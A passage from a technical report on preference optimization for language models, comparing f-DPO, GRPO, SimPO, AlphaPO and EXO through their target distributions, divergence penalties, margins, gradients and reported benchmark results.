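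The meaning of q varies between papers. A Tsallis penalty of order k produces a q-exponential with index 2 − k, so sparsemax is "q = 2" in the Atari paper, where q is the order of the penalty, and "q = 0" in *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, where q is the index of the q-exponential. Papers also use "mass-covering" differently. The Atari paper calls penalties of order above 1, which have negative α, more mass-covering than KL, while Wang and colleagues apply the term to forward KL, at α = 1.

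### Fitting a power reward to comparisons

Putting β f′(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model gives the f-DPO loss, the average over comparisons of

−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios π/π_ref for the preferred and rejected responses. For the α-family the implicit reward is (β/α)(1 − u^(−α)). It is a *power reward*, since it depends on a power of the policy's probability where DPO uses the logarithm. (AlphaPO, another method, uses a power reward without a reference model.)

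For positive α, this reward has an upper bound of β/α and no lower bound. Take forward KL with β = 0.1 and suppose that people prefer one response to another at 2 to 1. The rewards must then differ by 0.69. Raising the preferred response above its reference probability adds less than 0.1 to its reward, so the policy must also lower the rejected response to less than about 15 percent of its reference probability. With a log reward, the policy could produce the same difference by raising the preferred response alone, if that response's reference probability were low enough to allow the increase.

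DPO's gradient pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down by equal amounts, but f-DPO with the α-family multiplies each push by that response's own u^(−α). At α = 1, a rejected response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability gets ten times the usual downward push, and a preferred response that has risen to ten times its reference probability gets a tenth of the usual upward push. The gradient is still weighted by prediction error, as in DPO, so the rejected response's decline does not necessarily keep accelerating.

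With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, every f that meets Wang and colleagues' condition leads to the same predictions of human choices. The policy can match the true reward differences, and the choice of f only determines which response probabilities correspond to them. If trained models differ in how accurately they predict those choices, the cause must therefore be limited data, a restricted policy, or the course of optimization, rather than the target.

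### The f-DPO experiments

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment with Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and Anthropic's HH dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured accuracy in predicting human choices and the diversity of 25 responses sampled for each test prompt. Entropy and distinct-2 (the share of two-word sequences that are unique) rise with diversity, while self-BLEU (the overlap among a model's own responses) falls.

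| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can tune. Diversity rises fairly steadily from reverse to forward KL, and the direction agrees with the targets above, where forward KL leaves more probability on inferior responses. The Jensen–Shannon results also fit, because the Jensen–Shannon f′ behaves like a logarithm near zero, so its target suppresses bad responses exponentially, much as reverse KL does.

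The accuracy column is harder to interpret. All six figures are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 comparisons. Each figure would then have a standard error of about three percentage points. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon would differ by a single comparison, and the reversal between α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap between the two KLs is too large to be chance. But the forward KL model scored not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had learned little about which responses people prefer. The target gives no reason to expect lower accuracy, so some of the extra diversity may reflect weaker learning. A fairer test would tune β separately for each penalty and compare diversity at equal accuracy.

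Sampling temperature also had a larger effect than the penalty on one diversity measure, distinct-2. For the reverse KL model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at temperature 1.0 increased it only to 0.210. These figures don't measure the quality of the responses at the higher temperature.

The ranking was partly different when GPT-4 judged the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The Jensen–Shannon model beat the reverse KL model, although it was slightly less accurate on HH. It also beat the α-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward KL model.

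Wang and colleagues also used the film-review task on which Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, and f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference. PPO became unstable when they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from each sample's reward. If the policy gives a sampled response a tenth of its reference probability, the forward KL term for that sample is 10 log 10 ≈ 23, while the reverse KL term is only 2.3 in magnitude. This variation makes it hard to estimate the value of a partial response. Moving the penalty from the reward to a separate loss term helped.

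Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of being right. The expected calibration error of one policy exceeds that of another by at most the average over prompts of 2√(2 KL), where KL is the divergence between the two policies. A policy that stays close to a well-calibrated reference is therefore well calibrated too. But calibration error can never exceed 1, so for a single prompt the bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 1/8. Even the mild target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is past that point, with a reverse KL of 0.20 to the uniform reference. In their experiment, calibration error grew during training and a larger β reduced the growth. This fits the idea that staying close to the reference preserves calibration, but it doesn't test the bound closely.

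### Later work on the choice of penalty

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the premise that forward KL is the way to get diversity. They solved for the targets of both penalties over a range of β, using a reward with two peaks of different heights. With either penalty, the target covered both peaks at some values of β but not at others. They conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. The running example partly supports this. Under forward KL, going from β = 1 to β = 0.1 cuts the chance of B or C from 41 percent to 6 percent, a much larger change than switching penalties at β = 1. At β = 0.01, the choice of penalty changes the chance of B or C enormously in relative terms, but a target that gives them less than 1 percent in total hardly counts as diverse.

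In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion for models trained on problems with checkable answers. They group solutions into strategies and prove that, under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed with either penalty.

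The reward lead needed to concentrate the target on the best option depends heavily on the divergence. With three options equally likely under the reference policy and two of them tied for second, the best option reaches 99 percent probability when its lead is about 3β for α = −1, 5.3β for reverse KL and 66β for forward KL. With any fixed penalty, a large enough lead still concentrates the target.

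That tolerance has a drawback when the rewards are uncertain, because the target can react sharply to errors in them. Wu and colleagues study a learner that collects comparisons as it goes, and they bound its total shortfall from the optimal policy. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds for every divergence that meets Wang and colleagues' condition, but its constant factor depends on how sensitive the target is to reward errors. A small error in (r − λ)/β changes a response's log-probability by u^α times as much. For reverse KL this factor is always 1. For forward KL it is u, so if a response rises from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty, its log-probability is about a thousand times as sensitive as under reverse KL. Mixing chi-squared with reverse KL gives a factor of 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1.

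Wu and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward. Consistent with this analysis, the chi-squared mixture had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL. But they measured each penalty's shortfall against that penalty's own objective, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty produces responses that people like better.

### GRPO's stationary policy

Forward KL has also entered training without anyone clearly choosing it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. It samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's *advantage*. This is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO raises the probability of answers with positive advantage and penalizes the model for moving away from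 a reference model.

The designers intended that penalty as an estimate of the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). For each sampled answer it equals π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, and its average over the policy's own samples is the reverse KL. But training uses the gradient of the estimate. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that differentiating the estimate with the samples held fixed leaves out the policy's effect on which answers appear. The result is −π_ref/π plus a constant, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). They call this "reverse KL", but in the terminology used here it is forward KL with respect to the reference.

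They then look for stationary policies, meaning policies that a further round of training would leave unchanged, and find that these satisfy

π(y) = π_ref(y)/[1 − (P(y) − P̄)/β],

where P(y) is the expected advantage of answer y in a group with answers drawn from π, and P̄ is the average of P under π. This is the same rational form as the α = 1 target. P takes the place of the reward and P̄ the place of λ, which for forward KL is also an average under the target itself.

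P, however, depends on the policy, so the equation describes a fixed point rather than a target that one could write down before training. In very large groups, P(y) is the reward's distance from the policy's average reward, measured in standard deviations. The stationary policy is then the forward KL target with βσ in place of β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. For the running example with β = 1, σ settles at 0.54, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09. As the policy concentrates on its best answers, σ falls and the penalty weakens.

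Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of two answers exactly. If the better answer always earns the higher reward and has a reference probability of 10 percent, the stationary policy at β = 0.04 gives that answer with probability 96.4 percent for groups of two and 99.9 percent for very large groups. They give this β as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library. For the same β and rewards of 1 and 0, the standard objective with a reverse KL penalty would give the worse answer a probability of about one in eight billion.

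The size of the reward gap doesn't affect GRPO in this case. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect as 1 and 0. If comparisons are noisy and groups have two members, the better answer gets a probability of at least 1 − β/γ, where γ is its chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. This bound holds however rare the answer is under the reference, provided its probability isn't zero. An exponential target has no such guarantee, because for any given reward, an answer that is rare enough under the reference stays rare.

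Vojnovic and Yun leave GRPO's clipping of large updates out of their analysis because they assume small steps. They also show how to undo GRPO's two departures from standard RLHF. Weighting each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's restores the reverse KL gradient, so the stationary policy again has an exponential form. If training also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the stationary policy has essentially the same form as the standard RLHF target.

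## AlphaPO: a length-normalized power reward without a reference model

f-DPO changes the shape of the implicit reward but still measures each response's probability against the reference model's. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) does the opposite: it keeps DPO's logarithm and drops the reference model. AlphaPO combines the two changes by using a power of the policy's own probability. Both SimPO and AlphaPO also adjust the reward for the length of the response, which changes the target considerably.

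### SimPO's reward

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Each token can only lower the sum, so long responses have low total probabilities even when every token is likely. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average instead:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. If p = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) is the *per-token probability* (the geometric mean over the tokens), the reward is simply β log p. A 20-token response with a probability of one in a million has a p of about 0.5.

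The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ),

where γ is a positive constant called the *margin*. The preferred response has to beat the rejected one by more than γ before the model counts the comparison as likelier than not.

Dropping the reference model cut running time by about 20 percent and memory use by about 10 percent. Meng and colleagues also argue that DPO's reward doesn't match the average log-probability that guides generation. Among training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a lower average log-probability for the preferred response. This isn't necessarily an error, because under DPO's target a preferred response can remain less likely than the rejected one if the reference model rarely produces it. Meng and colleagues also sampled responses for their main benchmark, and sampling draws responses according to their total probability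 rather than their average.

That benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. For a Mistral 7B model with only basic fine-tuning, SimPO scored 21.5 percent and DPO 15.1. SimPO's score fell to 16.8 without the margin and to 11.9 without length normalization, and removing length normalization also led to long, repetitive text. With an instruction-tuned Mistral model, removing the margin lowered the score by only about one point, while removing length normalization lowered it by 13.

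The logarithm in the reward can be derived in much the same way as DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy. DPO's derivation then gives the reward β log π, with no reference model. They describe length normalization and the margin as practical additions that don't follow from this derivation.

### AlphaPO's reward

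Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep SimPO's loss and margin but use the reward

r_α(x, y) = β(1 − π(y|x)^(−α/|y|))/α = β(1 − p^(−α))/α.

As α goes to 0, the reward approaches β log p, the SimPO reward, because p^(−α) = exp(−α log p) is close to 1 − α log p when α is small. At α = 1 the reward is β(1 − 1/p), and at α = −1 it is β(p − 1), which is linear in the per-token probability.

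| Per-token probability p | α = −1 | α = 0 (SimPO) | α = 0.25 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.76 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −2.30 | −3.11 | −9.00 |

These are the rewards for β = 1. They nearly coincide for likely responses and separate as p falls. A small change in log p changes the reward by βp^(−α) times as much, so changing α also changes the effective β. At p = 0.1, AlphaPO with α = 0.25 is as sensitive to small changes in log p as SimPO with a β 78 percent larger.

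### The target and the length of responses

Gupta and colleagues do not state AlphaPO's target distribution explicitly. The derivations and numerical examples from here up to the discussion of gradients are this report's own. They apply the method of the previous sections to the AlphaPO loss.

Suppose first that there is no margin and that the policy fits Bradley–Terry preferences perfectly. Its implicit rewards then equal the true rewards plus a constant c for each prompt. Setting β(1 − p^(−α))/α equal to r + c and solving gives

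p(y) = [1 − α(r(y) + c)/β]^(−1/α), and π(y) = p(y)^|y|.

For SimPO, p(y) = exp((r(y) + c)/β).

If every response has n tokens, AlphaPO's reward is (β/n)(1 − π^(−α/n))/(α/n). This is the α-family's reward with exponent α/n, strength β/n, and the constant 1 in place of the reference probability. Responses of 100 and 400 tokens therefore have different exponents and strengths, so no single α-divergence between whole-response distributions covers both. The exponents are tiny for long responses (0.001 for 250 tokens at α = 0.25), but they still matter because the total log-probability grows in magnitude with length.

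The strength β/n makes the target very sharp. With SimPO at β = 2.5, a typical setting, 250-token responses have an effective β of 0.01. A 2-to-1 human preference then becomes odds of 2^100 to 1 between the two responses.

When two responses have equal rewards but different lengths, their per-token probabilities are equal, so the shorter one has a higher total probability. The table shows the SimPO targets at β = 1 for the running example, in which A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1.

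| Tokens in A, B, C | Target for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.52, 0.36, 0.12 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.42, 0.43, 0.14 |

Doubling every length has the same effect as halving β. Lengthening only A lowers its probability, and once A is six tokens long, B is more probable, although people still prefer A to B two times in three. Only the probabilities in the first row match the shares of people who would put each response first.

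The SimPO target also maximizes an explicit objective, the average under the policy of

r(y) + β(1 − log π(y))/|y|.

The logarithmic term is a length-normalized entropy bonus, and the remaining term, β/|y|, favors short responses. The regularizer therefore depends on response length, unlike an f-divergence, which applies the same function f to every response.

### When an exact fit exists

The formula for π(y) describes a real policy only if some c makes the probabilities sum to 1. No per-token probability can exceed 1, so implicit rewards are never above zero and c can be at most −r_max, where r_max is the highest true reward. At c = −r_max, the best response alone has probability 1, so the total is at least 1, and lowering c shrinks every term in the sum.

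For α at or above zero, the terms shrink toward zero as c falls, so the total equals 1 at exactly one value of c. Such a c always exists if the set of possible responses is finite, as it is when developers cap response length.

For negative α, the reward can't fall below −β/|α|. The largest possible gap between two responses is therefore β/|α|, and no fitted preference probability can exceed σ(β/|α|). With β = 2.5, this ceiling is 92 percent at α = −1 and 78 percent at α = −2. If people prefer one response to another more often than that, no policy can match that rate.

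Staying under the ceiling doesn't guarantee that a normalizing constant c exists. Take the running example with one-token responses, α = −1 and β = 2.5. The reward gaps require A's probability to exceed C's by 0.72 and B's to exceed C's by 0.44. Even if C has zero probability, the probabilities sum to 1.16, so no c exists. In general, c exists for negative α only if the probabilities sum to at most 1 when the worst response has zero probability. In this example, that requires β to be at least 2.89. This is equivalent to the threshold of β = 0.96 at which C dropped out of the α = −1 target in the previous section, because the uniform reference probability of one third triples the penalty's effective strength there.

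A toy model of text shows how much an exact fit over all possible responses requires. Suppose all responses have the same length, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and ten of them continue the text sensibly at each position. All sensible responses have one reward, and all the others, mostly gibberish, have a lower one. Gibberish responses vastly outnumber sensible ones, and without a reference model, only their lower reward makes each of them less likely than a sensible response under the target distribution.

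Under SimPO with β = 2.5, the target distribution gives sensible responses half its probability only if people prefer them to gibberish at odds of 10 billion to 1. At α = 0.25, the required reward gap is seven times larger. At α = −1, an exact fit exists only if people prefer sensible responses to gibberish at odds of no more than about 1.3 to 1.

SimPO and AlphaPO models don't produce gibberish, so they can't be close to these exact targets over all possible text. They start from a competent model, and training stops before they move far from it. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence from the starting model to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with either method also stayed close to it. Because the starting model doesn't appear in the loss, it influences the result through the course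 of training rather than through the target.

Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize posts, using the policy's own samples instead of a fixed dataset. They used a reward model with either a KL penalty or a length-normalized entropy bonus. Their code adds −(β/|y|) log π(y) to each sampled response's reward and treats the result as a constant. A policy is stationary under this procedure when the modified reward is the same for every response, which is also the condition for SimPO's target without a margin.

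At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, the policies with the entropy bonus exploited errors in the reward model. Lower rates helped the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models but not the 2.8-billion one, which never improved on its starting point. For the smallest model, the stable runs did about as well without an entropy bonus. Each setting had only one run, so the odd pattern across sizes may be chance. Çağatan and Akgün attribute the instability to the entropy bonus growing as sampled responses become less likely, whereas a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The entropy bonus also favors the very many unlikely responses in the toy model.

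### How the margin distorts the fit

Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin a "home advantage" in Bradley–Terry models. The home team in sport is known before the match, but SimPO subtracts γ from the reward of whichever response the annotator preferred. For two responses with equal rewards and γ = 1, the loss assigns each verdict a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. These probabilities add up to 0.54 instead of 1, so the loss is no longer the likelihood of a model of human choices.

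To find the distortion, suppose that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at odds of ρ to 1, and let d be the fitted reward gap. A fraction ρ/(ρ + 1) of the comparisons contribute −log σ(d − γ) to the loss, and the rest contribute −log σ(−d − γ). Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives a quadratic equation for e^d, with the solution

e^d = ½[(ρ − 1)e^γ + √((ρ − 1)²e^(2γ) + 4ρ)].

Without a margin, e^d = ρ, so the fitted odds match the human odds. At human odds of 3 to 1 and γ = 1, the best-fitting gap is about 1.78 instead of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the fitted rewards correspond to odds of almost 6 to 1. The margin leaves the gap at zero when human preferences are evenly split and increases it by nearly γ when they are strong.

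Because the added amount varies, the best gaps for different pairs can no longer all be achieved at once. The table shows this for the running example at γ = 1. The last column assumes that annotators compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | True gap | Best gap for this pair alone | Gap when one set of rewards fits all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.68 |
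| A over C | 1.79 | 2.64 | 2.79 |

The true gaps add up, since 0.69 plus 1.10 is 1.79, but the separately fitted gaps of 1.20 and 1.78 sum to 2.98, which doesn't match the third fitted gap. No single policy can therefore fit all three, and the best fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data. With one-token responses and β = 1, this shifts SimPO's target from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, which is similar to lowering β by about a third.

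Çağatan and Akgün, like Gupta and colleagues, see the margin γ as a fixed substitute for DPO's reference term, which shifts each comparison by the reference model's log-odds. But the reference term changes sign when the annotator's verdict is reversed, so the probabilities of the two verdicts still sum to 1, while γ always counts against the preferred response. Gupta and colleagues show that putting the reference back into SimPO is the same as giving each pair its own margin. Putting it back into AlphaPO instead multiplies each response's β by π_ref^(α/|y|). *AlphaDPO*, a separate method with a similar name, also varies the margin from pair to pair, on the grounds that a uniform margin doesn't account for how strong each preference is.

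As Meng and colleagues increased the margin, the model ranked a steadily larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. They suggest a trade-off between learning the rewards and keeping probabilities well calibrated. The formula for e^d supports the calibration part, since a larger margin exaggerates every preference that isn't a tie.

The instruction-tuned experiments, however, had no 3-to-1 preferences to exaggerate. A reward model scored five sampled responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair that was labeled only once. With such one-sided data, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and γ mainly keeps updates large for longer.

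### Which updates α strengthens

Gupta and colleagues analyze AlphaPO mostly through its gradient. As in f-DPO, the preferred and rejected responses have separate weights. The update raises log p for the preferred response with weight βp_w^(−α) and lowers it for the rejected one with weight βp_l^(−α). The prediction error σ(γ − δ), where δ is the current reward gap, scales both weights.

Theorem 3.1 in the AlphaPO paper describes the size of the gradient for extreme values of α. As α goes to minus infinity, both weights vanish, and so does the gradient. As α goes to plus infinity, the limit depends on whether the preferred response already has the higher per-token probability. If it does, the reward gap grows exponentially with α and σ(γ − δ) shrinks much faster than the weights grow, so the gradient again vanishes. If it doesn't, nothing offsets the growing weights, and the gradient generally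 becomes infinite.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with one-token responses, β = 1 and no margin. One response has a log-probability of −1 and the other −2, and they consider a model parameter that changes both probabilities at the same rate. (The published text gives one of these rates as 0, but its figures require both to be 1.)

| α | Gradient size, correctly ordered pair | Gradient size, wrongly ordered pair |
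|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 47 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^(−8) | 383 |

A large α of either sign damps updates on correctly ordered pairs, but a large positive α greatly amplifies updates on wrongly ordered ones. Whether a modest α damps the update on a correctly ordered pair also depends on β. In the table, raising α from 0 to 0.25 strengthens that update, but with β = 2.5, the value in the Mistral experiments, the same change weakens it from 0.89 to 0.55.

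The gradient's size also doesn't show whether the preferred response becomes more likely. In this illustration the parameter moves both probabilities together, and for the correctly ordered pair, gradient descent lowers both at every α in the table except −2, where it raises both. The direction changes at α = −1. Gupta and colleagues prove in general that the slope of the reward with respect to π decreases as π rises exactly when α is at least −|y|. Any α used in practice satisfies this for responses of normal length. Gupta and colleagues connect this decreasing slope with *likelihood displacement*, in which the preferred response loses probability during training along with the rejected one.

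Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which a small gradient step on one comparison raises the preferred response's probability. It is easiest to read in terms of average log-probabilities. Let κ be the effect on the preferred response of a push on the rejected response, relative to the effect of an equal push on the preferred response itself. If κ is 0.9, pushing the rejected response down takes away nine tenths of what an equal upward push on the preferred response adds. The condition then becomes

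(p_l/p_w)^α ≥ κ.

If κ is zero or negative, the condition always holds. SimPO has α = 0, so its preferred response gains probability as long as κ is below 1, whatever the current probabilities. With α = 0.25, the threshold is 1.19 if the preferred response is half as likely per token as the rejected one, and 0.84 if it is twice as likely. A positive α therefore makes it easier for the preferred response to gain probability while the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and harder once the order is right.

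Corollary 3.3 expresses this as a threshold α₀ for positive κ. The preferred response gains if α is at least α₀ for wrongly ordered pairs, or at most α₀ for correctly ordered pairs. These directions are right, but the printed formula for α₀ inverts the ratio of gradients. Rearranging the theorem's condition gives α₀ = −log κ/log(p_w/p_l).

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing many interacting examples is hard, so they also trained Mistral and Gemma models with α from −2 to 2. Probabilities changed most when α was near zero and least when it was far from zero in either direction. In the first tenth of training, when the models still ranked many pairs in the wrong order, the preferred responses became more likely for every α above −2, as the corollary would suggest.

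The AlphaPO paper attributes the method's better results at small positive α to milder likelihood displacement than SimPO's. The theory only partly supports this. Once a pair is in the right order, a positive α makes each step more likely to lower the preferred response's probability, so any benefit must come from smaller steps or from gains earlier in training.

### Win rates

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model generated five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and one of two reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM, selected the best and worst. The Arena-Hard benchmark has 500 difficult prompts, uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and does not correct for length.

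| Model and reward model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AlphaPO, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | SimPO, Arena-Hard (%) | AlphaPO, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, PairRM | 39.18 | 42.05 | 45.37 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, PairRM | 21.96 | 29.71 | 33.03 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3, ArmoRM | 47.19 | 51.66 | 53.01 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2, ArmoRM | 67.83 | 73.72 | 74.13 | 59.0 | 57.7 |

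The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and AlphaPO leads on all four, by more than three points with PairRM data and by less with ArmoRM data. On Gemma, however, AlphaPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate without the length correction was 65.89 percent, below SimPO's 67.36, and both methods trailed DPO's 60.7 on Arena-Hard. Gupta and colleagues point to the judge's preference for long answers, since AlphaPO's were slightly shorter.

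The best α was 0.25 for Llama-3 and Mistral and 0.1 for Gemma. Performance fell on either side of the best value, more steeply toward negative values. In the f-DPO experiments, no α above zero beat ordinary DPO on accuracy. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to length normalization.

Most of the head-to-head comparisons change something besides α. For Llama-3 with PairRM, the AlphaPO run used a margin of 2.5, while the SimPO run used about 1.4. By the formula for e^d, the larger margin would turn a 3-to-1 preference into fitted odds of about 24 to 1, and the smaller one into about 8 to 1. The Mistral run and the other Llama-3 run used higher learning rates than their SimPO counterparts. Only the Gemma runs differ in α alone, and the gain there was 0.4 points. The sweeps over α are better evidence that a small positive value helps, although the effective strength of β also changes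 with α.

Meng and colleagues had also reported higher SimPO scores in nearly the same set-up, 44.7 percent for Llama-3 and 32.1 percent for Mistral. AlphaPO beats these scores by less than one point. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so a difference this small could easily be noise.

None of these results measure how close a policy is to a target distribution. A win rate is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to one competitor's, and a policy can raise it by concentrating on its best answer. In the running example, if the competitor always answers B and the judge agrees with people on average, a policy that always answers A wins 67 percent of the time. One that answers A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares of people who would put each first, wins 57.5 percent.

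## Why DPO is described as both reverse KL and forward KL

Wang and colleagues present DPO as the reverse KL case of f-DPO. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO minimizes a forward KL, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for image generators in *α-DPO*. The reverse KL here is the penalty toward the reference model, which determines DPO's target, while the forward KL concerns how DPO fits the policy to that target.

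*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also studies the fit, but it uses "reverse KL" to mean KL(target‖policy), so DPO is again a reverse KL method there. The α labels can mislead in the same way. DPO is α = 0 in f-DPO, where α describes the penalty, and α = 1 in f-PO, where the same formula describes the fit.

### The pairwise loss as a KL divergence

Suppose that a fraction p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and that the policy's implicit rewards predict a fraction q. Over many verdicts on this pair, the average log loss is

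−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) splits this into two parts:

H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). H(p) measures how much people disagree, and training can't change it. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the KL from the human preference probabilities to the model's, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

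For A and B in the running example, p is 2/3 and H(p) is 0.637. A policy equal to the reference predicts q = 1/2 and has a loss of 0.693, so its KL is 0.057. DPO's target policy predicts q = 2/3, which equals p, so its KL is zero.

The derivation doesn't use the formula for q, so it holds for both log and power rewards. In the running example, the two rewards have different targets, but both targets predict the true preference rates, so the KL is zero for both. Changing the reward's shape therefore changes the target but not this divergence. SimPO's margin is an exception, because the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts don't sum to 1.

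### From pairs to whole responses

KL(p‖q) compares predictions about a single choice between two responses. To relate it to a divergence over all responses, Ji and colleagues extend the DPO loss to K responses drawn from the reference model. Response i has a weight w_i under the reward model, proportional to exp(r_i/β_r), and a weight m_i under the policy, proportional to (π/π_ref)^(β_π). Each set of weights sums to 1, and β_r times β_π equals the usual β. The extended loss is −Σ w_i log m_i, which is KL(w‖m) plus a constant.

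They prove that as K grows, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of a forward KL over all responses. The argument is simplest for β_π = 1. The average of π/π_ref over the reference model's responses is 1, so with many draws m_i approaches π/(Kπ_ref). Likewise, w_i approaches π*/(Kπ_ref), and averaging over the draws turns KL(w‖m) into KL(π*‖π).

Ordinary DPO does not reach this limit because it uses only two responses, often from models other than the reference. Even a large K may not be enough to estimate the average of π/π_ref once the policy has moved far from the reference. For example, a response whose probability has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 contributes a tenth of that average but appears only about once in 10,000 draws from the reference.

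DPO also sets β_r to 1 and β_π to β. In the limit, this compares π_ref exp(r) with a flattened policy proportional to π^β π_ref^(1−β). With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the target puts 99.9 percent of its probability on A, but the flattened comparison gives B and C together 40 percent of the weight. A forward KL from the target to the policy would give them almost no weight.

Single human verdicts can replace a reward model's weights here without harm. The log loss is linear in the labels, so conflicting verdicts average to the human probabilities.

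The difference between pairs and whole responses matters when the policy can't reach the target. In the earlier example, where B and C must have equal probability, minimizing the forward KL to the target gives A 0.60, and minimizing the reverse KL gives it 0.63. DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference gives A 0.615 if annotators compare every pair equally often, 0.50 if they only compare A with B, and 0.75 if they only compare A with C. Neither KL over whole responses depends on which pairs annotators compare, so DPO is only approximately a forward KL method outside Ji and colleagues' limit.

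### EXO and the effect of hard labels

Ji and colleagues want to minimize the reverse KL to the target because the penalized reward objective does so. They also cite a proof that language models, which generate one token at a time, can't represent every target of this exponential form. Their method, *efficient exact optimization* (EXO), keeps the weights w and m but minimizes KL(m‖w). As K grows, the direction of EXO's gradient approaches that of the penalized reward objective. When a reward model supplies w, EXO and the extended DPO loss share a target, because both reach their minimum when m equals w.

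With human verdicts, EXO gives the preferred response a weight of 1 − ε and the rejected one a weight of ε. Ji and colleagues set ε to 0.001, because a weight of zero would make the loss infinite. These hard labels shift the optimum. They sit inside a logarithm, so conflicting verdicts no longer average out to the human probabilities. Averaging the loss over verdicts and setting its derivative to zero gives

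log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε).

For a 2-to-1 preference, the fitted odds are the cube root of 999, or about 10 to 1. These odds depend on ε, and at ε = 0.01 they would be 4.6 to 1.

Han and colleagues' f-PO generalizes EXO by allowing any f-divergence between m and w. With human verdicts, it uses the same smoothed labels as EXO, so most choices of f also shift the optimum. The table gives the fitted odds at ε = 0.001.

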